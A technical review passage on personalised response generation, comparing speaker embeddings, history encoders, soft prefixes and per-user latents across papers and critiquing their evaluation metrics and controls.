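*Guiding Variational Response Generator to Exploit Persona* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed several speaker-focused measures. One of them, user-language perplexity, measures how well a separate, simple language model trained on the person's own messages predicts the dialogue model's reply. The usual test measures how well the dialogue model predicts the person's real reply. If this person often writes "chippy tea", the reply that scored 0 on BLEU gets a good score on user-language perplexity.

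Wu and colleagues trained the separate model on everyone's messages and then adjusted it to each user, leaving out users with too little text. The model predicts each word from the one before it, so it detects favourite words and word pairs but not longer habits, such as how someone builds an argument. It also doesn't use the original message, so a reply made of the person's catchphrases could score well without answering the question.

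For another of their measures, users-distinct, the researchers give the model one message, generate a reply for each of several users, and divide the number of different words in the replies by the total number of words. If three users' replies are "I live in London", "I live in Texas" and "I live in Madrid", 6 of the 12 words are different, so the score is 0.5. Three identical replies would score 4/12, or 0.33. A second version counts word pairs instead.

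Wu and colleagues used these measures to test their own model, PAGenerator, which adds a random element to each reply. Before writing a reply, the model draws a list of numbers, z, from a bell-shaped distribution. A network computes the centre and width of this distribution from the message and the user's vector. During training, a second network computes another distribution for z from the same inputs and the real reply. The usual penalty for this kind of model includes the distance between the two distributions, so the first network learns to produce a distribution close to the second network's.

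Such a model can learn to predict replies well while largely ignoring the user's vector. PAGenerator therefore has two further penalties, which compare the real user's vector u with a vector for an unknown user:

R₁ = max(−γ₁, D(u) − D(unknown))

R₂ = max(−γ₂, σ²(u) − σ²(unknown))

D is the distance between the two distributions. The first penalty falls as the user's own vector brings z closer to what the real reply requires than the unknown vector does. In an invented example where D(unknown) is 2.0 and γ₁ is 0.1, lowering D(u) reduces this penalty only until D(u) reaches 1.9. The second penalty applies to σ², the spread of z, on the reasoning that one known person's possible replies should vary less than a stranger's.

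The main test used about a million exchanges among 12,857 users of Douban, a Chinese social network. Eleven annotators voted on whether each generated reply reflected the user's persona, after reading up to 100 of that user's messages.

| Model (Douban) | User-language perplexity | Users-distinct, single words | Replies judged to reflect the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speaker | 200.4 | 0.115 | 1.6% |
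| Speaker Model | 163.6 | 0.183 | 9.6% |
| Random z, no speaker | 225.9 | 0.367 | 3.8% |
| Random z with user vector | 174.5 | 0.377 | 12.2% |
| PAGenerator | 153.3 | 0.406 | 13.4% |

The Speaker Model's replies fitted the users' own language better than the baseline's, with user-language perplexity 18% lower. Single-word BLEU, a standard score, barely reflected this improvement, rising from 0.29 for the baseline to 0.31 for the Speaker Model. PAGenerator lowered user-language perplexity further.

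Users-distinct is harder to trust. The model with a random z and no information about the user scored 0.367, twice the Speaker Model's score, because its random numbers made replies differ from one "user" to the next. A simple correction would be to also generate several replies for the same user and count only the extra variety between users. The problem didn't arise on a smaller set of film dialogue, where the random model scored 0.122 and the Speaker Model 0.228.

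The film data also show that neither of these two measures is enough alone, because one can improve while the other gets worse. When Wu and colleagues removed the first penalty from PAGenerator, user-language perplexity improved from 32.2 to 29.6, but users-distinct fell from 0.251 to 0.209. Film characters share many phrases, and a reply made of these phrases can fit each character's language without distinguishing that character from the others.

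The annotators' votes come closest to measuring likeness, because the annotators had read the user's messages. They recognised the user in fewer than one in seven of the best model's replies, and in 22.8% on the film data. It's hard to know how bad this is, because Wu and colleagues didn't report the same vote on real replies, and a reply like "Yes, me too" reveals little about its author even when a person wrote it.

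### Whether personality traits come through

Xing and Fernández (2018) include real text for comparison in *Automatic Evaluation of Neural Personality-based Chatbots*. They rebuilt the Speaker Model, trained it on the same two television comedies and had it reply as each of the 13 characters to lines from film subtitles. After removing the 100 most common replies, they had about 700,000 replies per character. They used existing software to estimate five personality traits, including extraversion and agreeableness, from batches of 500 replies, and a classifier to predict each batch's character from the five scores.

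The reported score is F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a character's batches and is usually right when it names that character. A perfect score is 1.

| Source of the lines | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Speaker Model | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Real scripts | 0.61 | 0.69 |

For *Friends*, the model scored a little over a third of the way from chance to the real scripts, and for *The Big Bang Theory*, about three fifths of the way. The vectors therefore preserve some differences in personality but lose many. The result depends on pooling 500 replies, so it is not evidence that a viewer could recognise a character from one line. Scriptwriters also make comedy characters more distinct than most Twitter users are.

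The classifier learned from generated replies and was tested on other generated replies, so its score measures how well it can tell the model's Ross from the model's Joey, not whether either resembles the character in the scripts. The score would have been the same if the model had swapped the two personalities. Training the classifier on the real scripts and testing it on the generated lines would have measured the resemblance directly.

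### What to compare a personalised model with

The weaknesses of these tests come partly from the baseline. The Speaker Model and its baseline learned from the same conversations with the same vocabulary, which is essential for comparing perplexity, but the Speaker Model is larger. Its speaker table and extra columns add about 78 million parameters. To rule out an effect of size alone, a researcher could retrain the Speaker Model with the speaker IDs shuffled among the replies, so that it has the same number of parameters but no information about anyone. Size is unlikely to explain the Twitter result, since extra parameters that carry no information usually make predictions on new conversations worse.

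A more revealing control is to give the trained model the wrong person's vector while keeping the message and the network the same. If the person's real reply is just as probable under a stranger's vector, the vector isn't personalising the model, even if the model beats its baseline. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports an example of this problem. The personal vector that steered its language model was mostly common to everyone, and the part that differed between people held only 0.4% of the vector's energy, a measure of its size.

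Cho and Cheong tested whether a model's answers revealed a person's Myers-Briggs type, and used another person's vector as a control. With the right person's vector, their classifiers ranked pairs of people correctly about 75% of the time. With another person's vector, they were correct 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Li and colleagues didn't report this control for the Speaker Model.

A large drop with the wrong speaker's vector can also overstate the benefit of the right one, because the wrong vector may be worse than none. In the two-word example with "england" and "u.s.", the model gave the true answer, "england", a probability of 0.35 without a vector and 0.80 with the right one. If a Texan's vector lowers it to 0.10, the swap reduces the probability by 0.70, but the right vector raised it by only 0.45 compared with no vector.

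Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this effect in a different task, sorting news articles into 15 categories. Their language model received vectors computed from six of a user's past articles. Replacing these with a random user's articles cut accuracy by 10.1 percentage points, from 79.4% to 69.2%. But a model trained without any history reached 77.1%, so the user's own history added only 2.3 points, and the rest of the drop came from the misleading history.

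Much of the misleading information was about topic. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between own and random histories was still 86% as large as with the full text. They then built artificial histories from other people's articles with the same categories and similar text. The user's own history did only 0.9 points better than these. For people absent from training, their own history did 0.65 points better than a similar user's, with a margin of error that included zero.

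*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across six tasks, including writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets. On a scale where the user's own records gave a quality score of 100, records from other people on matching subjects gave 99.1 and a stranger's whole profile gave 98.0. The user's identity may matter little for the tasks in both studies, and should matter more in a conversation about someone's home or family. The results still show why a comparison with the wrong person should use someone with similar interests, and why it also has to include a model trained without any speaker.

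Another way to hold the topic constant is to collect several people's replies to the same message. The differences between people that make extra references a problem for BLEU are useful here. Suppose Ann and Ben both answered a public question about dinner. With invented probabilities, a model might score their replies like this:

| | Ann's vector | Ben's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's real reply | 0.02 | 0.005 |
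| Ben's real reply | 0.03 | 0.06 |

With Ann's vector, the model gives Ben's reply a higher probability than Ann's, perhaps because his is a common phrase. But the correct pairing has a combined probability of 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.0012, which is eight times that of the swapped pairing, 0.005 × 0.03 = 0.00015. Each reply and each vector appears once in both products, so a common phrase or a vector that makes every reply more probable can't decide the result. Over thousands of messages, the test would measure whether the vectors distinguish one person from another.

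If Ann lives in Leeds and Ben in Texas, though, a model could pass using only their countries. The fall in perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2 is ambiguous in the same way. Because the test conversations came from later months, the fall is good evidence that the vectors captured something lasting about the speakers, but vectors that recorded only nationality, age group and favourite subjects might have produced much of the same gain. To separate the individual from the group, the test would need pairs of similar people, such as two Leeds students who support the same football club. Nobody ran the test on the 2016 model, and its replies were not read by anyone who knew the users. Friends and relatives have read the replies in tests of more recent systems.

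## Speakers with little or no history

The 2016 speaker table has no row for anyone missing from the training data, so the model cannot imitate them. People who appear only rarely have a row, but training has adjusted it only a few times. *Personalized Response Generation with Tensor Factorization* (Wang, Luo and Yang, 2021) notes that most users take part in only a few conversations, which may leave their embeddings undertrained. *MCP* (Huang, Dou and colleagues, 2022) adds that a table with a row for everyone is impractical on a large platform. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers tried to make up for missing or undertrained rows with other text by the same person, then with other people's vectors, and finally with networks that compute a vector from whatever the person has written.

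### Other text by the same person

Twitter users typically write many more standalone posts than replies. A sequence-to-sequence model can't learn from these posts directly, because they don't answer anything. *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models* (Luan, Brockett and colleagues, 2017) instead uses them to train an autoencoder, a network that reads a text and reproduces it. The autoencoder has its own encoder but shares its decoder with the dialogue model. Training begins with conversations among 7,000 other Twitter users. It then alternates between batches of those conversations, which keep the decoder able to answer messages, and batches of the target person's posts, which move its word choice towards theirs.

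Luan and colleagues built two versions, one with a separate model for each person and one with a single model that everyone shares. In the shared model, each new person starts with a random speaker embedding, which is then trained on the autoencoder batches. The 20 target users had at least 9,000 posts each, and none of their conversations were in the training data. Perplexity on their real replies fell from 61.2 for a baseline trained without their posts to 39.8 for the separate models and 43.2 for the shared one. BLEU rose from 1.31 to 1.69 for the separate models and 2.25 for the shared one. The paper's introduction gives gains of up to 46.2% in BLEU and 23.0% in perplexity, which match neither version. Judges who had read five of a person's tweets attributed the shared model's replies to that person significantly more often than the baseline's. Perplexity improved most for people with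 an obvious role or style, such as a technical support worker and someone who used a lot of exclamation marks. People who mostly chatted about daily life gained little.

Nine thousand posts is a lot of text, so this method only helps with people who write a lot but converse little. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Personalized Response Generation as Domain Adaptation*, used only 2,000 chat messages from each of five volunteers. They trained a general model on a million exchanges from Chinese forums, then continued training a copy of it on each volunteer's messages. These came without the messages the volunteers had been answering, so the researchers found the most similar forum reply to each one and used the message before that reply instead. The model could learn a volunteer's phrasing from these pairs, but not how the volunteer had responded to what someone actually said.

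Zhang and colleagues then ran an early acquaintance test, in which someone who knows a person tries to tell them from a model. One tester, who knew all five volunteers well, sent each of them 50 messages without knowing that a chatbot was involved. The volunteers decided at random whether to answer themselves or let the model answer. Afterwards, the tester attributed 50 of the model's 142 replies (35%) to the volunteer. When the tester judged only model replies, outside a live chat, the figure was 45 of 250 (18%). The researchers suggest that the volunteers' own messages made the model's replies more believable, partly because the volunteers continued whatever topic had come up. They don't report how often the tester recognised the volunteers' real replies, so both percentages are hard to interpret.

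Their data also include 35 messages that all five volunteers had answered. On these, each model's words overlapped most with those of its own volunteer. The overlap averaged 19.5% with that volunteer and 12.3% with the others. For one volunteer, though, their own model's overlap was only 0.3 percentage points higher than that of another volunteer's model.

### Borrowing from other people

Both of these methods require further training for every new person. *Variational Hierarchical User-based Conversation Model* (Bak and Oh, 2019) avoids this by estimating a new person's vector from those of that person's conversation partners. Bak and Oh trained their model, VHUCM, on 770,739 Twitter conversations among 27,152 users. Before training, they built a network linking users who had conversed, and used an existing algorithm to give linked users similar vectors. A new user's vector is the average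 of their conversation partners' vectors plus random noise. This assumes that people who talk to each other tend to become more alike.

Adding user vectors to the same underlying model lowered perplexity from 71.1 to 65.3, and starting from the network vectors lowered it further to 62.7. To simulate newcomers, Bak and Oh took a smaller network of 2,187 users and removed all the conversations between some pairs. When only one person in a conversation was new, the borrowed vector improved the replies on all three measures. When both were new, there was no vector to borrow, and the model did no better than one without user vectors.

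A borrowed vector is not based on anything the newcomer wrote. If the newcomer has only one known partner, the vector is the partner's with noise added, so the model replies roughly as the partner would. The replies may fit the newcomer's social circle without sounding like the newcomer.

Wang and colleagues borrowed from other people in a different way, which they adapted from recommendation systems. An online shop may have a table of customers and films in which nearly every cell is empty, because each customer has rated only a few films. It can estimate the missing ratings by learning a short list of numbers for each customer and each film, along with a rule for combining them. Wang and colleagues did this for 4,724 Reddit users and 39,187 questions. Instead of a rating, each cell contains a vector p of 512 numbers that represents the user's answer to the question, so the table has three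 dimensions and mathematicians call it a tensor. The training data covered fewer than one cell in a thousand. For question i, user j and position k in the answer vector:

pᵢⱼₖ = Σₐ Σ_b Σ_c g(a,b,c) × q(i,a) × u(j,b) × r(k,c)

Here q, u and r are lists of 50 numbers for the question, the user and the position, and g is a shared block of 50 × 50 × 50 weights. The full table would need about 95 billion numbers, but this version needs 2.3 million. Each user's 50 numbers affect the predicted answers to every question, including questions the user never answered. The decoder starts from a mixture of 80% encoder state and 20% answer vector.

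To measure likeness, Wang and colleagues trained a separate language model on the replies of each of 500 users. They then counted how often the right user's model was among the five that best predicted a generated reply, which would happen 1% of the time by chance. The rate was 1.5% without user information and 5.8% with the tensor, compared with 25.4% for people's real replies. The method helps with people who have written only a few replies, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem of new users. Like a new user, a question absent from training has no list of numbers, which seriously limits the method in open conversation.

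### Computing the vector from past replies

A history encoder replaces the table with a network that turns anyone's past replies into a user vector. All users share the network's weights, so training doesn't have to store anything for each individual. *One Chatbot Per Person* (Ma, Dou and colleagues, 2021) introduced DHAP, a dialogue model built around such an encoder.

DHAP relies on attention, a method of combining many vectors into one. The network scores how well each vector matches a query vector, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and computes the weighted sum of the vectors. A Transformer is a network made of layers of attention, each of which updates every word's vector with information from all the other words.

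The history encoder is a six-layer Transformer. Its input is up to 25 of the person's past replies, joined end to end with a special marker at the front. The final vector for this marker becomes the person's general profile, a user vector that does not depend on the new message. The encoder also produces a vector for every word in the past replies, and DHAP uses these word vectors later.

A second encoder, a simpler relative of the LSTM, reads the new message. Its starting state comes from the general profile, so it can process the same message differently for different people. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a programmer may think "The new MAC is so beautiful" is about a laptop, while someone interested in fashion may think it is about lipstick.

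The third part is a memory of past exchanges. Each entry has a key, which is a vector for a message the person once received, and a value, which is a vector for their reply. DHAP scores each key against the new message and uses the scores to weight the values it combines. For example, if someone asks about dinner, past exchanges about lunch, football and work might score 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the combined vector mostly reflects how the person replied about lunch. This vector is the second profile, and DHAP recomputes it at every word of the reply.

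The decoder receives both profiles and the encoded message. It can generate a word from the general vocabulary of 40,000 words or copy one from the person's past replies, and it adds up the two possibilities:

p(word) = p(generate) × p(word | generate) + p(copy) × p(word | copy)

The copying probability of a word is the total attention on each place it occurs in the person's history. Suppose the person often writes "chippy", which has a probability of 0.001 in the general vocabulary, and its two occurrences in the history receive attention of 0.2 and 0.1. If the decoder generates with a probability of 0.8 and copies with a probability of 0.2, the word's total probability is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.061. Copying makes the word about 60 times as likely, even if no one else in the data uses it. A small network recalculates the balance between generating and copying at each word.

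Ma and colleagues trained DHAP on 8.6 million exchanges from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and 24 million from Reddit. For Weibo, three annotators read 100 replies from each model alongside the user's history and marked whether each reply reflected personal information from that history.

| Model | Single-word BLEU, Weibo | Single-word BLEU, Reddit | Replies judged to reflect the user |
|---|---|---|---|
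| No speaker | 3.3 | 1.8 | 19% |
| Speaker embedding | 5.0 | 2.6 | 25% |
| DHAP | 9.3 | 6.9 | 56% |
| Real replies | – | – | 84% |

Removing the general profile lowered the Weibo score from 9.3 to 7.7, more than removing the memory (8.5) or the copying (8.3). Ma and colleagues also measured how many words a generated reply shared with the person's history, but this measure is easy to inflate. When they forced the decoder to copy every word, the shared-word score rose from 7.0% to 9.3%, while BLEU fell to 5.0.

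DHAP can in principle imitate a person whose replies were not in its training data, but Ma and colleagues did not test this in this experiment. They split each user's replies by date, so everyone in the test set also had replies in the training set.

### Selecting the useful parts of a history

DHAP did best with about 25 past exchanges and became unstable with more than 30. One likely reason is that attention divides its weight among all the exchanges. Suppose one past exchange is relevant and has a score of 3, and all the others score 0. Softmax weights them in proportion to e³, about 20.1, for the relevant exchange and 1 for each of the others. Among 25 exchanges, the relevant one gets a weight of 20.1/44.1, or 0.46. Among 200, it gets 20.1/219.1, or 0.09, and irrelevant replies make up the other 91% of the combined vector.

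In *Less is More*, Zhong, Dou and colleagues (2022) filter a person's conversation history before the decoder receives it. Their model, MSP, first finds ten other users whose past conversations resemble the person's. It then uses a 15-topic classifier to keep only the exchanges from all these histories that are on the same topic as the new message. Finally, it selects the most important words, up to 200 on Weibo and 30 on Reddit, and puts them in front of the message.

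Nobody had labelled which words were useful, so Zhong and colleagues made approximate labels. They generated a reply without any user information, then counted a past sentence as useful if it resembled the part of the real reply that the generated one lacked. Their model scored 11.9 on single-word BLEU on Weibo, compared with 9.3 for DHAP. Annotators found that 67% of its replies reflected the user, compared with 55% for DHAP and 76% for real replies.

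Much of MSP's improvement came from other people's words. Removing the words of similar users lowered BLEU from 11.9 to 6.4, while removing the person's own words lowered it only to 9.4. The personalisation score fell by almost the same amount in both cases, from 0.297 to 0.238 without the person's own words and to 0.245 without those of similar users, although Zhong and colleagues write that removing the person's own words does much more harm to personalisation. MSP may be predicting what people with this person's interests usually write.

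*RECAP* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2023) also draws on the person's own past replies. It predicts a vector for the reply the person is about to write, based on the current conversation and their history, and retrieves the past replies closest to it. Similarity to the new message would be a rough guide, because a past reply on another subject may be a better example of how the person writes. One version uses vectors that represent style, another uses vectors that represent meaning, and a third takes half its replies from each. A second network compresses the ten retrieved replies into 30 vectors for each layer of the decoder, which the decoder treats as if they came before the conversation. The decoder is DialoGPT, a language model already trained on 147 million Reddit discussions, which Liu and colleagues trained further along with the rest of the system.

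They also tested new people directly. Of 115,000 Reddit users, they used 100,000 for training and a different 10,000 for the test. To score style, they used a form of authorship verification, in which software compared each generated reply with two real ones, one by the person being imitated in another forum and one by a stranger in the same forum. The reply passed if its style was closer to that of the person being imitated, which would happen half the time by chance.

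| Model (people absent from training) | Perplexity | Style test | Persona rating, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, no history | 31.3 | 51.1% | 1.58 |
| DialoGPT with ten recent replies | 29.7 | 64.0% | 1.84 |
| DHAP | 30.0 | 61.5% | 1.76 |
| MSP | 30.5 | 59.6% | 1.85 |
| RECAP, style version | 29.5 | 64.1% | 2.03 |
| Real replies | – | 66.2% | 2.47 |

The second row shows the simplest way of using a history, in which Liu and colleagues put the person's ten most recent replies in front of the message. This beat both DHAP and MSP on perplexity and style, even though DHAP had been upgraded with pre-trained Transformers. RECAP did slightly better still, but its style version selects replies with the same style software that scores the results, which may give it an advantage. RECAP's lead is clearer in the human ratings, but these came from only two people, one of the paper's authors and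 a friend of an author. The style software recognised real replies only 66.2% of the time, so a score of 64% means that it could barely tell the imitation from the real person, though a friend might find it easier.

All these encoders need some text, and short histories remain difficult. Huang and colleagues pretrained a history encoder to recognise when two altered versions of a history belong to the same person, for example after hiding all the replies to one acquaintance. Their model's single-word BLEU score was higher than DHAP's on Weibo (9.7 versus 9.3) but lower on Reddit (6.6 versus 6.9).

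### Whether learned embeddings are weaker

Zhong and colleagues write that user-ID embeddings "perform badly". Liu and colleagues cite that paper when they call such embeddings ineffective, but they don't test any themselves. The strongest evidence is the DHAP table above, where the speaker embedding scored 5.0 BLEU on Weibo and DHAP scored 9.3.

There is less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. Ma and colleagues report scores of 4.997 and 9.324 for two models on Weibo, and Zhong and colleagues report 4.994 and 9.324 for the same models, even though the first dataset had 300,000 users and the second had 46,973. Huang and colleagues repeat the original scores. The three papers probably report one set of measurements, although Zhong and colleagues did collect new human ratings, which were similar (24% for the speaker embedding and 55% for DHAP).

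The comparison also changes several things at once, because DHAP has a Transformer, a memory and a copying mechanism that the speaker baseline lacks. A fairer test would replace the history in DHAP with a learned embedding, but Ma and colleagues did not try this. The Weibo users averaged only 29 replies each, about 23 of them for training, compared with 92 turns per person in the 2016 data. A shortage of text can't fully explain the gap between the two models, since it was just as wide on Reddit, where users averaged 77 replies.

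Wu, Ma and Yang, in *Personalized Response Generation via Generative Split Memory Network*, gave their model two memories built from a person's Reddit history. One contains comments that the system retrieves from that history. The other contains facts such as pets, home and favourite things, which simple text patterns extract (a noun after "I love", for instance). Perplexity was 110.9 with no user information, 92.6 with a speaker embedding, 80.0 with the comment memory and 72.2 with both memories. The model learned each speaker embedding from only about five replies, while the memories drew on histories of at least 100 comments. Even so, the embedding achieved nearly 60% of the improvement that the comment memory did.

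Wang and colleagues made the most balanced comparison. They chose active users and added either a speaker embedding or a memory of ten relevant past replies to the same LSTM model. In their test with 500 users, the right person's language model ranked in the top five for 3.8% of replies with the embedding (57 of 1,500) and 3.7% with the memory (55 of 1,500), so the two methods did about equally well. Using both raised the figure to 5.0%. The embeddings started from an average of the person's past replies. When they started from random numbers instead, the figure was 2.9%, about two thirds of the way from the 1.5% with no user information to the 3.7% with the memory.

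Learned embeddings work for people with plenty of text in the training data, and Bak and Oh also found a clear gain when they added user vectors to an otherwise identical model, so calling the embeddings "ineffective" is too strong. However, they need many replies per person and cannot represent anyone who is absent from the training data.

### What changes when anyone's history will do

With a speaker table, the people a model could imitate were fixed when its training ended. Once a history encoder has been trained on strangers' conversations, anyone with access to the model and a person's past replies can imitate that person without further training. This works even if the person kept their posts out of the training data or started writing long after the model was finished. Deleting a person's row from a speaker table would stop the older model from imitating them directly, but a history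 encoder can rebuild their vector from any surviving copy of their messages.

Imitating someone also takes little text. In Liu and colleagues' test, ten recent replies from a new person were enough for the imitation to score within about two percentage points of that person's real writing on the style software. The researchers warn that someone could use their model to mimic individuals maliciously because it works for people it was not trained on. They recommend keeping each person's history on that person's device, and they permit use of the model only on public datasets or with the consent of the person it imitates. These safeguards do little to protect someone who posts publicly, since others can copy the posts and a public dataset may already include them.

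## User vectors and per-user adapters in large language models

Large language models are Transformers with billions of weights, trained on huge amounts of general text. They can already write in many styles, so personalising one mostly means giving it information about a particular person. In 2025 and 2026, researchers did this in three ways: they put the person's writing, or a summary of it, in the prompt; they put a soft prefix, a short series of learned vectors, before the prompt; or they attached a per-user adapter, which changes some of the weights the model applies to every word.

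### Serving a person and speaking as them

Much of this research aims to build better assistants rather than to imitate users. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, in which the model takes on a persona, from personalisation, in which it adapts to the user's persona. If a vegetarian who writes short messages in lower case asks a personalised assistant where to eat, it would suggest a vegetarian restaurant, probably in full sentences, whereas a model imitating her would answer someone else's question about dinner, perhaps with "dunno, somewhere cheap". The same user vector could support either task, depending on what the rest of the system has learned to produce from it.

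The benchmarks also differ in which of these they measure. The most common is LaMP (Language Model Personalization), and LongLaMP is its counterpart for longer texts.

| Test | What the model has to produce | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem | The multiple-choice answer that best suits a user | Serving the user |
| LoCoMo | Answers about a long conversation between two people | Recall |
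| LaMP: citations, film tags, product ratings | A choice or score the user gave | Predicting the user's judgement |
| LaMP: headlines, paper titles, tweets | Short text the user wrote | Writing as the user |
| LongLaMP: reviews, Reddit posts | Longer text the user wrote | Writing as the user |

The writing tasks come closest to imitation, although none is a conversation. Researchers usually score them with ROUGE-1, which counts the individual words the output shares with the user's real text, so it has much the same weaknesses as BLEU.

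Even on these tasks, a higher score from a judge may not mean a better imitation. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system's titles for academic papers were rated 10.5% higher than the titles the researchers had written themselves. That is a good result for a writing assistant, but no imitation can resemble a person more than the person's own words do.

### Text in the prompt

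A system can avoid training for each person by storing the person's writing and adding some or all of it to the prompt with each new question. The model then has to process the added text every time. Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personal Memory*, measured response time and accuracy on PersonaMem with an eight-billion-parameter model. With the user's whole history in the prompt, about 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each answer took 3.8 seconds and 53.3% were correct. Retrieving only eight relevant passages reduced the time to 1.8 seconds and the accuracy to 44.5%.

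Few methods imitate a user's writing better than retrieving samples of it for the prompt. Song and colleagues compared several methods on the same model. On product reviews, the model's ROUGE-1 score was 0.292 without any user information and 0.398 with four of the user's past reviews in the prompt. A method that added a written summary of the user scored 0.322, possibly because a summary can describe a writer as dry or enthusiastic without including the phrases that person uses. Persona-Plug, a soft-prefix method, scored 0.396, and adapters trained separately for each user scored 0.295.

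### Personality Latents

Cho and Cheong's method, Personality Latents, learns a free vector for each person from prediction errors, as the Speaker Model did, but uses a large language model whose weights stay fixed. The vector, called a latent, has 128 numbers. A small two-layer network, the projector, turns the latent into 24 vectors of the same length as the model's word embeddings. The model, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, processes these vectors as if they were 24 extra words at the start of the prompt, though they need not match any real words.

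A soft prefix enters the model only once, whereas the 2016 decoder received the speaker vector at every word. The model can still attend directly to the prefix as it generates each word, so the prefix's influence doesn't have to pass through the words in between, and its effect can vary with the surrounding words.

Cho and Cheong trained the system on posts and essays by about 9,500 people, without using any personality labels. For a post x by person i, with another person j from the same batch, training reduces the sum of four penalties:

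L = L(reconstruction) + L(margin) + L(encoder) + 0.01 × L(size)

L(reconstruction) = −log p(x | prompt, zᵢ)

L(margin) = max(0, 0.15 + N(x, zᵢ) − N(x, zⱼ))

L(encoder) = ‖f(posts of i) − zᵢ‖²

L(size) = ‖zᵢ‖²

The reconstruction penalty is the usual penalty for failing to predict the person's own words. In the margin penalty, N(x, z) is the prediction penalty on post x when the model uses latent z. Suppose Ann's post has a prediction penalty of 3.00 with her own latent and 3.05 with Ben's. The margin penalty is then 0.15 + 3.00 − 3.05 = 0.10, and it falls to zero once the prediction penalty with Ann's latent is at least 0.15 lower than with Ben's. The system can also meet this margin by making Ben's latent worse at predicting Ann's posts, which would not improve the imitation of Ann.

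The size penalty keeps the latents from drifting to values that make the generated text worse. The encoder penalty trains a history encoder f to predict each person's latent from their posts. It changes only the encoder, so it doesn't pull the free latents towards values that are easier for the encoder to predict. In early tests, Cho and Cheong used an encoder alone, and it did no better than a standard statistical compression of the same inputs. They could not tell from this whether 128 numbers were too few or the encoder was producing the wrong ones. Training the latents directly rules out the encoder as the cause.

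New people have no trained latent, so the encoder estimates one. An existing authorship network first turns each of up to 32 posts into 512 numbers, and the encoder uses attention to combine them into a single latent. The system can use this estimate immediately or refine it with 60 more training steps on the person's posts, four posts at a time. Refinement changes only the latent's 128 numbers and takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. The refined latents end up quite different from the estimates, with an average cosine similarity of 0.635 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation).

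Cho and Cheong tested the method on 360 people who were not in the training data, 120 from each of three collections. The model answered eight neutral questions and twelve interview questions as each person. One neutral question was about a plan the person had looked forward to that fell through at the last minute, and one interview question was about what they would do in the first ten minutes at a party where they knew only one person. Classifiers trained on real posts by other people then estimated personality from the answers.

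The table gives the AUC, which is the proportion of pairs the classifier ranks correctly when each pair has one person from each end of a scale. Guessing would give 0.5. One collection used the four Myers-Briggs (MBTI) scales as labels, and a collection of essays used the Big Five, a set of five traits with stronger scientific support.

| How the model receives the person | MBTI, neutral | MBTI, interview | Big Five essays, neutral | Big Five essays, interview |
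|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined latent | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.563 | 0.588 |
| Encoder's estimate only | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.579 | 0.573 |
| Persona-Plug | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| DEP | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.564 | 0.595 |
| Traits stated in the prompt | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.601 | 0.526 |
| Five of the person's posts in the prompt | 0.592 | 0.656 | 0.560 | 0.567 |
| Another person's latent | 0.499 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 0.513 |
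| No information | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.487 |

In the MBTI evaluation, refined latents scored 0.782 on interview questions, compared with 0.632 for Persona-Plug. On both sets of questions, the right person's latent scored higher than someone else's by a wide margin. The model in the last row had no information about anyone, so it should have scored 0.5 apart from random variation. It scored 0.556 on the interview questions, so gaps of about 0.05 may mean little.

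Much of the lead comes from the 30-second refinement stage. Without it, the encoder's estimate scored slightly below Persona-Plug on the neutral questions. Persona-Plug and DEP, which Cho and Cheong rebuilt for the comparison, had no such stage, and the prompt baseline contained only five posts. The table therefore compares complete methods and does not show that a free latent is a better way to represent a person.

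The Big Five results are much weaker. On the essays, a plain prompt stating the person's predicted traits did best on the neutral questions, and DEP was slightly ahead on the interview questions. On the third collection, which has Big Five scores for Reddit users, Persona-Plug had the highest correlation between predicted and recorded scores, at 0.208. The refined latents reached 0.135 and 0.164.

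These figures measure how well a classifier can predict someone's personality labels from the answers, not how closely the answers match that person's style. Many people share the same labels, so if two people with the same four MBTI letters swapped latents, the overall AUC would be unchanged, even if a friend of either could tell the answers were wrong. The result also doesn't depend only on copied style. Cho and Cheong repeated the scoring with two text encoders not designed for authorship, and the refined latents still came first for MBTI, with 0.686 and 0.790 on the interview questions.

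### Persona-Plug and DEP

A latent stays the same for every question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*, instead compute a new vector for each question. One encoder turns each item in the person's history into a vector hᵢ, and another turns the question into a vector x. The vector for the soft prefix is then

P = Σᵢ wᵢ × Proj(hᵢ), where wᵢ = exp(x · hᵢ) / Σₖ exp(x · hₖ)

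The weights wᵢ are larger for past items that resemble the question, much like the memory in DHAP, and Proj is a shared projector. Every past item contributes, whereas retrieval uses only a few. When Liu and colleagues kept only the four items with the highest weights, accuracy at tagging films fell from 56.5% to 49.2%. On tweets, the ROUGE-1 score barely changed, from 0.534 to 0.530.

With an 11-billion-parameter model, Persona-Plug scored 0.537 on tweets, compared with 0.449 for the same model without user information and 0.461 for the best retrieval method. However, Persona-Plug's shared parts had been trained on the task and the model without user information had not, so some of the gain could come from learning the task rather than the person. *CURP* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this with a different model. A trained prefix shared by all users scored 0.451 on tweets,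 no better than the untrained model's 0.457, while Persona-Plug scored 0.536. The shared prefix had far fewer trainable parameters, but the comparison suggests that the users' histories mattered.

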